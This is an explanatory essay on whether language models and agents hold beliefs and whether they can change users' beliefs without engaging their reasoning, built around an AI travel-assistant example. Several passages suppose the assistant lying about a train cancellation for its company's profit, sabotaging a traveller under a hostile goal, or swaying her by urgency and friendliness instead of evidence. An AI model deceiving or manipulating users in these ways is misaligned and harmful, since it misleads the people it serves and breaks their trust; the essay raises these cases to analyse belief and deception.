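# Can AI systems have beliefs, and can they change ours without our reasoning?

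## What a belief is, and how a language model produces its answers

To believe something is to take it to be true. People do this constantly, mostly without noticing. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether a machine can do it, and language models have intensified the disagreement. Language models are neural networks that developers train to continue text and then usually train further to converse and carry out tasks. A related dispute is whether these models can change what their users believe without engaging the users' reasoning.

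Suppose a traveller with a ticket for the 10:40 train asks an AI travel assistant to check her journey. The assistant replies that the 10:40 is cancelled and that it has booked her on the 9:15 instead. If a human clerk had done this, we would readily say the clerk believed the 10:40 was cancelled, because that belief would explain both the message and the booking. The assistant likewise produced a sentence with the right meaning and acted in a way that makes sense if the sentence is true. Whether that is enough for it to have the belief depends on what a belief is and on what goes on inside the assistant.

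### Propositions, beliefs and degrees of belief

"The 10:40 train is cancelled" and its French translation have the same meaning. Philosophers call the meaning a sentence expresses a proposition, which is either true or false. People can take different attitudes to the same proposition. A traveller might fear that the train is cancelled, doubt it, or hope for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) describes belief as, roughly, the attitude of taking a proposition to be true. Someone can believe a proposition without thinking about it. For example, a man who believes plaid ties are hideous still believes it during weeks when he doesn't think about ties.

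Beliefs are supposed to match the world and desires are not, a difference philosophers call direction of fit. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* explains that a belief is true if the world is as the believer takes it to be, whereas a desire is satisfied if the world comes to be as the person wants it. Suppose the traveller wants the 10:40 to run and believes that it is cancelled. If the train is running after all, her belief was mistaken and she should give it up. If it is cancelled, her wish goes unmet, but she made no mistake in having it. The corresponding test for the assistant is whether it would withdraw the claim and offer her the old booking back if the railway issued a correction.

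Beliefs also vary in strength. A degree of belief, or credence, is a number from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true), usually determined through betting. If a ticket pays $1 when a proposition is true and nothing when it is false, someone with degree of belief *p* in the proposition expects the ticket to return *p* dollars on average, so she should pay up to *p* dollars for it. For example, someone who thinks a restaurant is three times as likely to be open as closed has a degree of belief of 0.75 that it is open, and should pay at most 75 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it is.

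The assistant's booking was a kind of bet. Suppose the earlier start costs the traveller the equivalent of $10 in inconvenience, and being stranded would cost her $200. If *p* is the probability the assistant gives to the cancellation, an assistant that minimises her expected loss will switch trains whenever 200*p* is greater than 10, that is, whenever *p* is above 0.05. We can therefore infer little from the booking alone, because an assistant that gave the cancellation one chance in ten would have done the same. The flat statement that the train *is* cancelled suggests a much higher probability, but even a high probability may fall short of belief in the ordinary sense. Some philosophers find it natural to say that someone with a ticket in a fair lottery doesn't believe she will lose, though her degree of belief is 0.9999, but does believe that her son is at school, though she is rather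 less confident of that.

Saying something is different from believing it. A Muscovite in 1937 could believe that Stalin's purges were wrong and tell no one. Language models may do the opposite and assert things without believing them. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) points out that a model can state that the Earth orbits the Sun, then say that the Sun orbits the Earth when it plays Aristotle.

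Supposing something is also different from believing it. A clerk asked to plan for a cancellation will reason from "the 10:40 is cancelled" to "take the 9:15" while fully expecting the 10:40 to run. Supposing is close to what philosophers call acceptance, a decision to stop inquiring and act as though a matter were settled. Scientists can accept a theory as a basis for research without thinking it literally true, and a cautious assistant might treat a train as cancelled because of one unconfirmed report.

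Knowledge requires more than belief. The traditional analysis defines it as justified true belief, and most later accounts still treat it as a kind of belief, even after Edmund Gettier's 1963 criticism of that analysis. If the 10:40 is running, nobody can know that it is cancelled, though the traveller can believe it. A true belief can also fall short of knowledge. If the assistant had read yesterday's notice, and the railway happened to have cancelled the train again today, few people would call the resulting belief knowledge.

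### How a language model works

A neural network consists of layers of simple units with connections between them, and each connection has a numerical strength, its weight. Nobody writes the rules by which a language model handles text; the weights come from training. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe the first stage, in which the network learns to predict the next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. From the tokens so far it computes a probability for every possible next token:

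P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

A trained model might give "be" the highest probability of coming next after "To be or not to". During training, an algorithm compares each prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over text that often runs to trillions of words. To write, the trained model picks a token according to its probabilities, adds it to the text and runs again on the longer text.

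This first stage yields a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Given a traveller's question, it might add three more questions, as if the text came from a web forum. To make the model usable, developers put it through post-training. They train it further on examples of good replies, then reward outputs that people prefer and, in mathematics and programming, answers that a computer can verify as correct. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) says that a model learns to play many characters by learning to predict text, and that post-training makes it good at predicting what one of them, a helpful assistant, would write. The character that a model presents in a conversation is its persona, which can change without any change to the weights.

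The objective used to train a language model does not fully describe what the model does. A network trained to predict text may learn to translate or solve mathematical problems because doing so improves its predictions. Finding out whether a given network has learned to do this requires experiments on the trained network. Some critics conclude from the training method that a language model only predicts tokens, which Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy. This conclusion also ignores post-training.

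Those experiments often look at internal activations, the numbers that the network computes between input and output. Each token enters as a vector, a list of numbers, which every layer revises using the surrounding text. Researchers have found directions in the space of these vectors, called features, that correspond to recognisable properties. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes how a model completes "Michael Jordan plays". Attention, the mechanism that lets one position in the text draw information from earlier ones, carries a "Michael" feature forward to the position of "Jordan". Further processing combines the two names into a feature for the man and retrieves an associated feature, "plays basketball", from the weights. Attention then carries this feature to the final position, where the model predicts "basketball". Even in Llama 3 70B, which is at least 20 times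 smaller than the leading models, the prediction at the 101st token draws on 64,000 attention links to earlier positions, each carrying 128 numbers.

The fact about basketball came from the weights. Today's cancellation cannot have come from there, because training ended before it happened and the weights do not change during a conversation. It has to reach the model through the input text, which includes the developer's instructions, the conversation so far and any documents or search results the system has added. Whatever might count as the assistant's belief about the 10:40 therefore exists only in this one running conversation, or instance, and not in others using the same model at the same time.

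So it is not obvious what the word "it" refers to in "it believes the train is cancelled". Beckmann and Butlin consider several candidates, including the trained model, the instance and the persona. The hardware is a poor candidate, since successive steps of one conversation may run in New York, Texas and California, and a single chip may serve many conversations at once.

Many models now also write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates the benefit with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model that doesn't write out steps answers "a sugar cube" and gives strained reasons for it. A reasoning model works through the riddle line by line, considers a pencil, a candle and coffee beans, and settles on the coffee bean.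 The steps help because they become part of the text from which the model predicts the next tokens. However, the steps are an unreliable record of how the model reached its answer. Millière and Buckner cite evidence that the logical validity of the written steps can have surprisingly little to do with whether the answer is right.

### From answering to acting

On its own, a model only produces text. A language agent is a model with a goal and access to memory and tools, and the software that connects these parts is its scaffolding. In the train case, the scaffolding passes the traveller's request to the model along with a list of available tools. The model produces a request, in a set format, for the status of the 10:40. The scaffolding recognises the format, queries the railway's website and adds the answer, a notice of cancellation, to the text. The model runs again on the longer text,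 uses its chain of thought to compare the other trains, and produces a request to book the 9:15, which the scaffolding carries out. Finally, the model writes the message that the traveller reads. One piece of information in the text can therefore affect both what the agent does and what it tells her.

Agents of this sort already buy train tickets. *The Tatkal test for AI agent Instinct* (Kawale, 2026) describes how an agent bought a last-minute ticket from Mumbai to Pune in September 2026. The railway's bot filter blocked it for 11 minutes. It then scanned 34 trains, found no seats of the right kind on the Deccan Express and switched within 18 seconds to the Udyan Express, where it booked a berth. Kawale had named both trains beforehand, so the agent's own contribution was the step from finding no seats on one to trying the other. NDTV Profit's *ChatGPT Astra Can Now Handle IRCTC Booking?*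 describes a case in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found only waiting-list places, asked the user what to do next and left the payment to him.

In software, the tasks are far longer. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page maintained by the Berkeley research group METR, estimates how long a task would take a human expert if an agent has a 50% chance of completing it. According to Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, this figure rose from about 30 seconds for the model behind the original ChatGPT to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The Opus 4.6 estimate has a wide range, from 5 to 66 hours, and since May 2026 METR has warned that its tasks cannot reliably measure anything above 16 hours. Later models have gone further. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*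 reports that Claude Fable 5.2 started from an empty folder, coordinated more than 1,000 subordinate agents for eight days and produced an operating system that boots on a laptop.

### What depends on the answer

People can agree on every step of this account and still disagree about whether the assistant believes that the 10:40 is cancelled. Dispositionalists judge by how a system tends to act, interpretationists by whether ascribing the belief predicts its behaviour, and representationalists by whether the right kind of inner state produces that behaviour. Sceptics hold that language models have no beliefs.

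Whether an assistant can lie depends on who is right about whether it has beliefs. Suppose it wrote that the 10:40 train was cancelled when the train was running all along. If the assistant took the train to be cancelled, it made a mistake. If it took the train to be running and wrote the same message anyway, perhaps because the booking company earns more on the 9:15, it seems natural to call the message a lie. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, observe that evaluators who test models for deception already assume that the models have beliefs, because deception is defined in terms of belief. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) extends this point to intention and agency, but concedes that no theory of belief is generally accepted and that ascribing beliefs to machines may be anthropomorphism.

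Ordinary explanations of behaviour rely on beliefs too. *Belief*, Mandelbaum and Ballarini's (2025) entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, gives the example of Sydney, who walks to the fridge because she wants a beer and thinks there is one inside. We can predict the assistant's behaviour in the same way. If it is told that the 10:40 is running again, it should offer to undo the change. Beckmann and Butlin regard ascribing beliefs to language models as remarkably useful for predicting what they do, and some philosophers argue from this usefulness that the beliefs are real. But the explanation has to hold across cases. "It believed the train was cancelled" explains very little if a slight rewording of the traveller's request would have produced the opposite answer.

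Some arguments about the moral status of AI systems start from the claim that these systems can have beliefs. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) bases its argument on the claim that language agents can have both beliefs and desires, and finds that almost all of the main theories of belief and desire allow this. Anyone persuaded by such an argument then has to decide whether the welfare at stake is that of a model, an instance or a persona.

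The traveller's own beliefs raise the second question, whether an AI system can change what people believe without their reasoning. Before the message she believed the 10:40 was running; afterwards she did not, and she left home early. The assistant need not believe anything to have this effect, since a departure board also changes people's beliefs. For her, what matters is how the change came about. The assistant may have shown her the railway's notice, which she could check for herself. Or it may have used an urgent tone and a friendliness that made doubt feel rude, in which case she did not form her new belief by assessing reasons, even if it happened to be true. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts manipulation and threats to human autonomy among the risks of AI, and it also cites research that used conversations with AI to weaken belief in conspiracy theories. A change of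 mind can look the same from outside in either case, so finding out whether a system persuaded someone or bypassed her reasoning takes evidence about how her belief changed as well as what she now believes.

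## The view that believing is being disposed to act

Salt in a dry jar is soluble because it would dissolve if someone put it in water. Solubility is a disposition, a tendency to respond in a certain way under certain conditions. Dispositionalists hold that a belief is a pattern of such tendencies. On their view, the travel assistant believes that the 10:40 is cancelled if it would say so when asked, would look for another train, would leave the 10:40 off a list of options, and so on. They think the assistant's internal workings matter only because they make these responses reliable.

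### From Bain to Ryle

Earlier philosophers often treated belief as something felt. For David Hume, to believe something was to have a particularly vivid idea of it. Engel (2005), in *Belief as a Disposition to Act*, traces the view that belief is a disposition to act to the psychologist Alexander Bain, who argued in 1859 that belief has no meaning apart from action. The American philosopher Charles Peirce adopted Bain's definition and added that a belief is a habit, which concerns what a person would do as well as what he does. Someone who believes fire is dangerous would jump back from a blaze if he met one, even if he never does.

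The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey made the idea more precise in his half of Ramsey and Moore's *Facts and Propositions* (1927). A chicken that has had unpleasant experiences with a certain kind of caterpillar stops eating them. We can say that it believes they are poisonous, and mean only that it avoids them because of those experiences. Avoiding them is useful if they are poisonous, but if they aren't, the chicken misses a good meal. Ramsey suggested that, in this sense, a belief that *p* is behaviour that is useful if and only if *p* is true. He was more interested in beliefs that people put into words, which he thought also involved a feeling of conviction. But he held that even these are important because of their causes and effects, and that no single action always follows from a given belief.

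In "Truth and Probability", written in 1926, Ramsey also worked out how to measure belief through action. The price someone will pay for a betting ticket reveals her degree of belief only if we know how much she values the money. Engel explains that we can work out either her beliefs or her desires from her bets if we already know the other, but that it is much harder to work out both from the bets alone.

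Ramsey's solution starts with a proposition that the person doesn't care about in itself, such as that a coin will land heads. Suppose she prefers prize A to prize B, but doesn't mind whether she gets A on heads and B on tails or the other way round. Then her degree of belief in heads is ½. The coin can now be used to measure her desires. If she is indifferent between receiving C for certain and tossing the coin for A or B, the value of C to her is halfway between theirs, and more comparisons of this kind fill in the rest of the scale. Finally, the train takes the place of the coin. If she is indifferent between C for certain and a gamble that gives her A if the 10:40 is cancelled and B if it isn't, then

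degree of belief that it is cancelled = (value of C − value of B) / (value of A − value of B)

If A is worth 100 to her, B is worth 0 and C is worth 90, her degree of belief is 0.9. The method assumes that her preferences are consistent, and Engel calls it highly idealised.

In 1932–33 Richard Braithwaite, Ramsey's friend and editor, defined believing that *p* as being "disposed to act as if p were true". Engel objects that this definition is too broad, because liars and people who are pretending also act as if things they don't believe were true. So does the clerk who plans for a cancellation he doesn't expect. A dispositionalist can reply that the clerk's other tendencies show what he believes, since he would still catch the 10:40 himself after work. Engel thinks the definition still leaves something out, because a person who considers a question and makes up her mind commits herself to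 the truth of an answer, and a habit of acting doesn't obviously capture that commitment.

Gilbert Ryle's *The Concept of Mind* (1949) replaced the single tendency with an open-ended set of them. *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (Schwitzgebel 2000) quotes Ryle's description of a skater who believes that the ice is dangerously thin. The skater says so, objects when others deny it and draws conclusions from it. He also skates warily, shudders, imagines disasters and warns other people. Ruth Barcan Marcus (1990) defined a believer as someone who, given their desires, needs and circumstances, is disposed to act as if a certain state of affairs obtained. An account like this has to include desires because a skater who wants his worst enemy dead may, in Engel's version of the case, advise him to walk out onto the ice.

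### Stalnaker's formula and the cancelled train

*AI Wellbeing* quotes an account of belief from Robert Stalnaker's book *Inquiry* (1984). To believe P is to be disposed to do what would help satisfy your desires, whatever they are, if P and your other beliefs were true. Stalnaker likewise explains desire in terms of belief. To desire P is to be disposed to do what would help bring P about if your beliefs were true.

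Suppose the assistant's goal is to get the traveller to her meeting, and it believes the 9:15 is running and has seats free. To apply the formula, we imagine a world where the 9:15 is running with seats free and the 10:40 is cancelled. In that world, booking the 9:15 gets her to the meeting and keeping the old ticket does not. An assistant that tends to book the 9:15, and to do the other things that would help her in such a world, therefore believes that the 10:40 is cancelled. The formula allows for false beliefs because the assistant can have these tendencies even if the 10:40 is actually running.

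Now suppose that a saboteur has given the assistant the opposite goal, to make her miss the meeting. In the imagined world, it would do this by leaving her on the 10:40 and telling her that everything is fine. The same belief now leads to the opposite act. Different beliefs can also lead to the same act. If the hostile assistant believed that the 9:15 was cancelled and the 10:40 was running, it would move her to the 9:15, as the helpful assistant did.

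| Assistant's goal | It believes the 10:40 is cancelled and the 9:15 is running | It believes the 9:15 is cancelled and the 10:40 is running |
|---|---|---|
| Get her to the meeting | Books the 9:15 | Keeps the 10:40 |
| Make her miss the meeting | Keeps the 10:40 | Books the 9:15 |

Someone who sees only that the assistant booked the 9:15 can't tell whether it is a helpful assistant with one belief or a hostile one with the other. Its message to the traveller doesn't settle this either, because a hostile assistant would also tell her that the 10:40 was cancelled.

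### The circularity objection

Roderick Chisholm turned this point into an objection in 1957. A man who believes that his aunt's train arrives in 25 minutes will set off for the station only if he wants to meet her and has roughly correct beliefs about how to get there. So any list of the behaviour that goes with the first belief has to mention a desire and other beliefs. An explanation of belief entirely in terms of behaviour would therefore be circular.

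One reply is to define all the mental states at once. Suppose our theory of the assistant is that reading a cancellation notice usually causes the belief that the train is cancelled, and that this belief, together with the desire to get the traveller to her meeting, usually causes a new booking. We can replace the two mental terms with variables:

There are states *x* and *y* such that reading a cancellation notice usually causes *x*, and *x* and *y* together usually cause a new booking.

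The result, called a Ramsey sentence, contains no mental words. The belief is whatever state fills the place of *x*, and the desire is whatever state fills the place of *y*. In 1972 David Lewis proposed doing this for our whole everyday understanding of the mind, with all its links between perception, belief, desire and action. By then, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, traditional dispositionalism had largely gone out of fashion.

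The clause about the notice also helps with the saboteur. If the assistant changed the booking after reading that the 10:40 was cancelled, it is more natural to suppose that it believed the 10:40 was cancelled and aimed to help than that it believed the opposite and aimed to harm. Stalnaker himself appealed to the causes of beliefs to settle such cases. But strict dispositionalists define belief only by its effects. Anyone who also counts causes has moved towards functionalism, the broader view that a mental state is defined by both its typical causes and its typical effects.

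Schwitzgebel responds by giving up the reduction. He wants to say when it is right to describe a particular person as believing something, and for that purpose he can freely mention her other beliefs and desires. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia points out, an account of this kind does little to show that the mind is wholly physical. Such an account also makes the assistant harder to assess, since anyone who doubts that it has beliefs is likely to doubt that it has desires.

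### Whether conscious experience counts

Philosophical behaviourism is the view that only outward behaviour, including speech, matters. Owens (2014), in *A Defence of Dispositionalism*, complains that philosophers have long confused behaviourism with dispositionalism, and so took the failure of the first for the failure of the second. Most dispositionalists also count cognitive dispositions, which are tendencies to move from one mental state to another. A traveller who learns that the 10:40 train is cancelled will tend to conclude that her friend won't be on it, whether or not she says so. *AI Wellbeing* calls a view narrow if it counts only behaviour and thought, and wide if it also counts tendencies to have conscious experiences. On a wide view, part of believing that the train is cancelled is being disposed to feel surprised, as well as look surprised, if it pulls in.

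Hilary Putnam's 1963 thought experiment about "super-Spartans", who feel pain but never wince, groan or complain, shows why behaviour alone isn't enough to account for mental states. We can similarly imagine a community that has beliefs about the trains but, on principle, never says or does anything to reveal them. Galen Strawson goes further with his "weather watchers", who have beliefs and desires about the weather but are built so that they can't act on them.

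A narrow dispositionalist can say that the secretive community would speak if its principles changed, and that both groups still draw conclusions from what they believe. Schwitzgebel adds that both would still have the right experiences. Each group also has an ordinary excuse for its silence, a contrary interest in one case and an incapacity in the other. He argues that if they lacked even the inner tendencies, we would have no reason to think they believed anything. These replies work fairly well for people, whose inner tendencies we can guess at from our own, but they are harder to apply to a machine. If an assistant never spoke or acted on a cancellation, we could not tell from its outputs alone whether it was a super-Spartan or lacked the belief.

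*AI Wellbeing* favours the narrow view, arguing that if an advanced alien species contacted us, we could know that they had beliefs and desires while unsure whether they were conscious. Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, defends the wide view with the example of someone who says that plaid dungarees are hideous and refuses to wear them, but who feels secret delight whenever she sees a pair, or experiences nothing except the sound of a trumpet. Most of us would hesitate to say that she believes they are hideous. But her experience conflicts with the belief, whereas a machine may have no experience at all, and Schwitzgebel accepts that people's intuitions about that case probably differ. He calls a being without experience an in-between believer at best, which is a milder claim than the sceptics' view that belief requires consciousness.

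### Belief as a profile

Schwitzgebel compares believing something to having a personality trait. Being hot-tempered is nothing more than tending to respond angrily to small provocations, cool off slowly after a fight and get frustrated easily. Each belief has what he calls a dispositional stereotype, the cluster of tendencies that people associate with it. A person has the belief if they have the whole cluster, and lacks it if they have none of it. No single tendency is necessary or sufficient. Even sincere assent isn't enough, because people sometimes assent to sentences they don't really understand.

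The tendencies hold only if other things are equal. Joe may believe that there is beer in his fridge and still not offer any to a guest, because he is stingy or because speaking would set off a bomb. Schwitzgebel holds that a lapse like this does not count against the belief if it is confined to special circumstances and Joe's other tendencies fit the belief. He doubts that any rule could separate these lapses from those that do count, and points out that scientific generalisations have similar exceptions.

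Many people have only some of the dispositions that go with a belief. Ellen, who studied Spanish at school, will readily agree that all Spanish nouns ending in "a" are feminine, yet she correctly treats "anarquista" as masculine when the anarchist is a man. We can say that she believes the rule if we want to know which side she would take in a debate, but not if we want to know whether she will make mistakes when she speaks. Geraldine sincerely denies that her teenage son smokes marijuana, but she is suspicious when he comes home late with bloodshot eyes, and in some moods she would tell her therapist that he does smoke it.

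A degree of belief of 0.6 would not describe Geraldine, because she is sometimes confident of one thing and sometimes of its opposite. Schwitzgebel thinks once we have described all her tendencies, there is no further fact about what she really believes. In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, he says the same of people who sincerely assert that all races are intellectually equal but are disposed to act as if they were not.

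People sometimes say one thing and act as if they believe another, which is a problem for the view that a belief is a single inner state that causes both speech and action. Owens discusses a suggestion by the philosopher Stephen Stich that the mind may keep "two sets of books", one for speech and one for other behaviour. Stich drew on a 1970 experiment by Storms and Nisbett, who gave placebo pills to people with insomnia. Those who were told that the pill would relieve their symptoms took longer than usual to fall asleep, and those who were told that it would make them worse fell asleep sooner. The researchers had predicted this because they expected the first group to still feel restless and infer that their thoughts must be unusually troubling, while the second group would blame the pill. When asked later about the change in their sleep, the participants talked about their thoughts but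 denied that the pill had played any part.

If beliefs had to be single inner causes, findings like this might mean that people have far fewer beliefs than we suppose, or none. Owens sees dispositionalism as a defence against that conclusion, because on this view ascribing a belief describes a person's overall pattern of dispositions without guessing at the mechanism behind it. If a language agent's statements and choices diverged, a dispositionalist would likewise describe where they diverge rather than try to decide which of them reveals its real belief.

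### Superficialism

Schwitzgebel calls his position superficialism because it makes belief depend entirely on facts near the surface: how someone acts, thinks and feels, and how she would do so in other circumstances. Brain states and low-level architecture don't count. He asks us to imagine an alien whose internal structure is as different from ours as possible. It recoils from an advertisement for plaid dungarees, would buy a pair only as a joke, thinks less of anyone who wears them, and has the matching thoughts and feelings. Most people, he suggests, would naturally say it believes plaid dungarees are hideous.

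He also argues from how we use the concept. Suppose we reserved the word "belief" for beings with our architecture and invented "schmelief" for beings with the same tendencies but a different architecture. Trina believes that the dungarees are hideous, and Jordan schmelieves it. We would soon want a third word for what they have in common. It would be the most useful of the three, because we could use it to predict which birthday presents either friend would like and apply it to new acquaintances without knowing their inner workings.

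Some philosophers object that a scientific account of belief should describe the underlying machinery. Schwitzgebel answers that such an account would cover only human or mammalian belief, and would rule out AI belief merely because the architecture is different. But he allows that architecture matters insofar as it supports the tendencies we care about. This concession is important for AI systems because nobody can observe how a system would behave in every situation, and knowing how it works is one way to predict its behavior in untested cases.

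### The machine that looks up every answer

In 1981, Ned Block devised a thought experiment against judging minds by their behaviour. Programmers write down every sensible conversation that could take place within, say, an hour, and store them all in a machine. At each turn, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the exchange so far and prints the next line. Nobody could build it, since even if a user had only 1,000 possible messages at each turn, covering 20 turns would take 1,000²⁰, or 10⁶⁰, entries. But if it existed, it would converse as well as a person, and Block thought it would have no intelligence of its own because its programmers had done all the thinking. Block was writing about intelligence, but the example works for belief too. The machine would say that the 10:40 was cancelled whenever appropriate, although it only ever searched a list.

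A behaviourist can accept that the machine has beliefs. Schwitzgebel notes that this is no odder than another consequence of behaviourism, that a block of balsa wood would have beliefs if it somehow always behaved like a believer.

A narrow dispositionalist may reply that the machine doesn't infer anything. Its statement that the 10:40 is cancelled and its recommendation of the 9:15 are separate entries, and neither leads to the other. This reply works only if inference is a real transition between inner states. If a tendency to infer is just a pattern in what the machine would say, the machine has it. Schwitzgebel explains cognitive dispositions through their links to behaviour and experience, so he can't exclude the machine on the basis of its wiring. If it has no experiences, it would fall short on his account for that reason.

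*AI Wellbeing* offers a different solution, in a discussion of puppets. However complex a marionette's behaviour is, we don't credit it with beliefs, because the puppeteer's thoughts about each movement explain that movement. The paper suggests that any system whose behaviour has to be explained this way is disqualified from having beliefs. This would rule out Block's machine, since a programmer thought about each reply, but not a language model, because in most cases nobody has thought about the particular reply it gives. The condition is less helpful if the machine's table of replies came about by accident, since nobody's thoughts would then explain the replies.

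### What a chatbot can satisfy

A chatbot that only produces text can't board a train or change a booking. It has no beliefs if belief requires dispositions to act physically in the world, but it might have some if dispositions to use language are enough. Schwitzgebel leaves open whether such systems are conscious. He introduces the term "belief*" for a state that requires only the right behavioural dispositions and the cognitive dispositions that can be explained in terms of them.

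Under his conditions, a language model believes* P if it consistently says P when asked and often says it when P is relevant to something else. It should rarely deny P or claim not to know, and should usually draw the obvious conclusions from P together with its other beliefs*. These tendencies should also be fairly stable unless it receives new evidence against P. For example, a model told that the 10:40 train was cancelled would, to believe* this, have to say so when asked directly and leave that train out when asked for the best way to arrive by noon.

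In March 2025 Schwitzgebel asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It first answered iron, giving it the atomic number 27, then listed iron as number 26 and correctly concluded that the answer was cobalt. ChatGPT 4.5 sometimes preferred waffles to eggs and sometimes the reverse. Schwitzgebel concluded that the models had no beliefs* on these subjects, but that they probably did believe* that Paris is the capital of France, which they stated consistently and used in their reasoning. Both models are now old, so the examples are more useful for showing how to apply the conditions than for judging current systems. They also show that a model can have a belief* about one proposition but not another.

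Engel distinguishes having a belief from having a tendency to form it. A man who is talking loudly may not believe that he is, but he will believe it as soon as someone tells him. This distinction raises a difficulty for any system that answers questions. A chatbot's correct answer may come from a state it was already in, or the chatbot may have worked it out only when asked. Schwitzgebel's requirement that P also turn up when it is merely relevant helps to separate the two cases.

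A further obstacle is that, on Stalnaker's formula, a system can't have beliefs unless it has desires that those beliefs help satisfy. *AI Wellbeing* questions whether a language model on its own has desires stable enough to make it an agent. This doubt is strongest for a base model, which will continue a text in any character's voice. Post-training gives a model a more constant tendency to be helpful, and someone who accepts Stalnaker's account of desire could count that as a goal. It would then matter how well the tendency persisted when the model changed persona.

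### What a language agent adds

*AI Wellbeing* rests its case on agents that researchers built in 2023 and placed in a simulated town called Smallville. Each agent starts with a written description of its job, relationships and goals. It records what it observes as English sentences in a file called the memory stream. The language model GPT-3.5 rates how important the memories are, draws general conclusions from them and writes a plan for the day, which the agent can revise as things happen. One agent, whose goal was to hold a Valentine's Day party, invited other residents, asked what activities they would like and used their answers in its planning.

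*AI Wellbeing* identifies the agent's belief that P with having a sentence in its memory stream stating that P, and its desire for P with having one stating that it desires P. These sentences count as beliefs and desires because the software passes them to the model, which uses them to make plans that determine how the agent acts and what it tells others. The agent therefore has tendencies to speak, reason and act that fit together in the way Stalnaker's formulas require. The paper concludes that every viable narrow dispositionalist theory implies that such agents have beliefs and desires.

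The travel assistant is similar, with the cancellation notice in place of the stored sentence. If the railway corrected the notice, an assistant with the right dispositions would offer to restore the old booking, stop recommending the 9:15 and give a different arrival time. A single successful booking, or a single party, is much weaker evidence, because the belief consists in what the agent would do across many situations. *AI Wellbeing* shows that language agents are the right kind of system to have beliefs on the narrow view, but whether a particular agent has a particular belief depends on how steady its behaviour is.

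Schwitzgebel describes a similar case in which a robot nurse's assistant leaves a patient's pills in a drawer and someone moves them while it is away. When the pills are due, the robot goes to the drawer, finds it empty and asks whether somebody has moved them. We would naturally say that the robot believed the pills were still there, and this false belief explains why it went to the wrong place. He expects that people will find this way of talking so useful that they will stop adding the asterisk, and that the ordinary meaning of "believe" will eventually change to include such robots.

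Critics may feel that the narrow view attributes belief too readily. *AI Wellbeing* accepts that on Stalnaker's or Marcus's theory even a simple program trained by trial and error could have beliefs, if it responded to changes in its surroundings in ways that promoted its goals. Ramsey's chicken example requires similarly little for belief. The paper treats belief as a matter of degree, with simple sensors near one end of a scale, adult humans at the other, and language agents much closer to the humans than self-driving cars are. On Schwitzgebel's wide view, a language agent with no conscious experience would be a clear case of belief* but at most a borderline case of belief, however well it behaved.

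## The view that a believer is whatever is best predicted by ascribing beliefs

Nobody would seriously suggest that the travel assistant is a saboteur that believes the opposite of every railway notice, even though such a saboteur would make the same bookings as a helpful assistant. The saboteur would have to have read "cancelled" hundreds of times and concluded each time that the train was running, for no reason anyone could give. Interpretationists make this kind of judgement about rationality part of what belief is. They hold that a system has the beliefs and desires that figure in the best overall interpretation of its behaviour, and that a good interpretation predicts what the system does and portrays it as largely rational.

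On this view, as Lederman and Mahowald (2024) state it in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. It does not require consciousness or any particular inner state, and very simple creatures may qualify.

### Dennett's intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, we use its physical make-up and the laws of physics. From the design stance, we assume that it will work as its makers intended. We can expect an alarm clock to ring at the time we set without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. From the intentional stance, we treat the thing as a rational agent.

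Dennett's essay "True Believers" (1981) describes how to take the intentional stance. We decide to treat the system as rational, then work out what it ought to believe and want, given its situation and purpose. We then predict that it will do whatever would further those desires if those beliefs were true.

The travel assistant has read a cancellation notice and can see the traveller's calendar, so it ought to believe that the 10:40 train is cancelled and that she has a meeting at noon. Its purpose is to help her, so it ought to want her to arrive on time. We predict that it will look for an earlier train and tell her about it. Making this prediction takes a few seconds, and the method works whichever language model the company uses. A prediction from the design stance would have to follow the network's calculations for every token, and one from the physical stance would have to follow the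 electrons in the chips.

Dennett imagined Martians who could calculate the physical behaviour of everything on Earth. One Martian and a human listen to a woman on the telephone. Her husband is bringing his boss home to dinner, and she asks him to pick up some wine. The human predicts that within the hour a car will stop outside and two people will get out, one carrying a bottle. The Martian can predict this only through an immense calculation, so the human's shortcut looks like magic to it. Dennett concluded that Martians who never took the intentional stance would miss patterns in human behaviour that are really there.

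In "Real Patterns" (1991) he explained what makes a pattern real by comparing it to data compression. Take a picture made of 900 black and white dots. Transmitting it dot by dot takes 900 bits, but if the dots form neat bars, a short instruction to draw the bars is enough. Now flip some dots at random. The sender can transmit the instruction along with a list of corrections, and on average the corrections need at least

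900 × H(q) bits, where H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

and q is the chance that any given dot was flipped. When q is 1%, this comes to about 73 bits. At 25% it is about 730, so describing the bars still saves something. At 50% it is the full 900, and there is no longer any pattern to describe.

Ascribing beliefs to a system is like describing a noisy picture of bars by saying where the bars are and listing the exceptions. It summarises a great deal of behaviour briefly, with the exceptions listed separately. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave iron the wrong atomic number and then the right one, its first answer was an exception, and we would look for the cause in how the network works. A few such errors leave the pattern intact, but if there are enough of them, the ascription and its exceptions together are no shorter than a list of what the system did. Two people could also describe the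 same picture equally well with slightly different bars and different exceptions. Dennett accepted that this can happen with beliefs, and that there may then be no further fact about which interpretation is right.

### The thermostat objection

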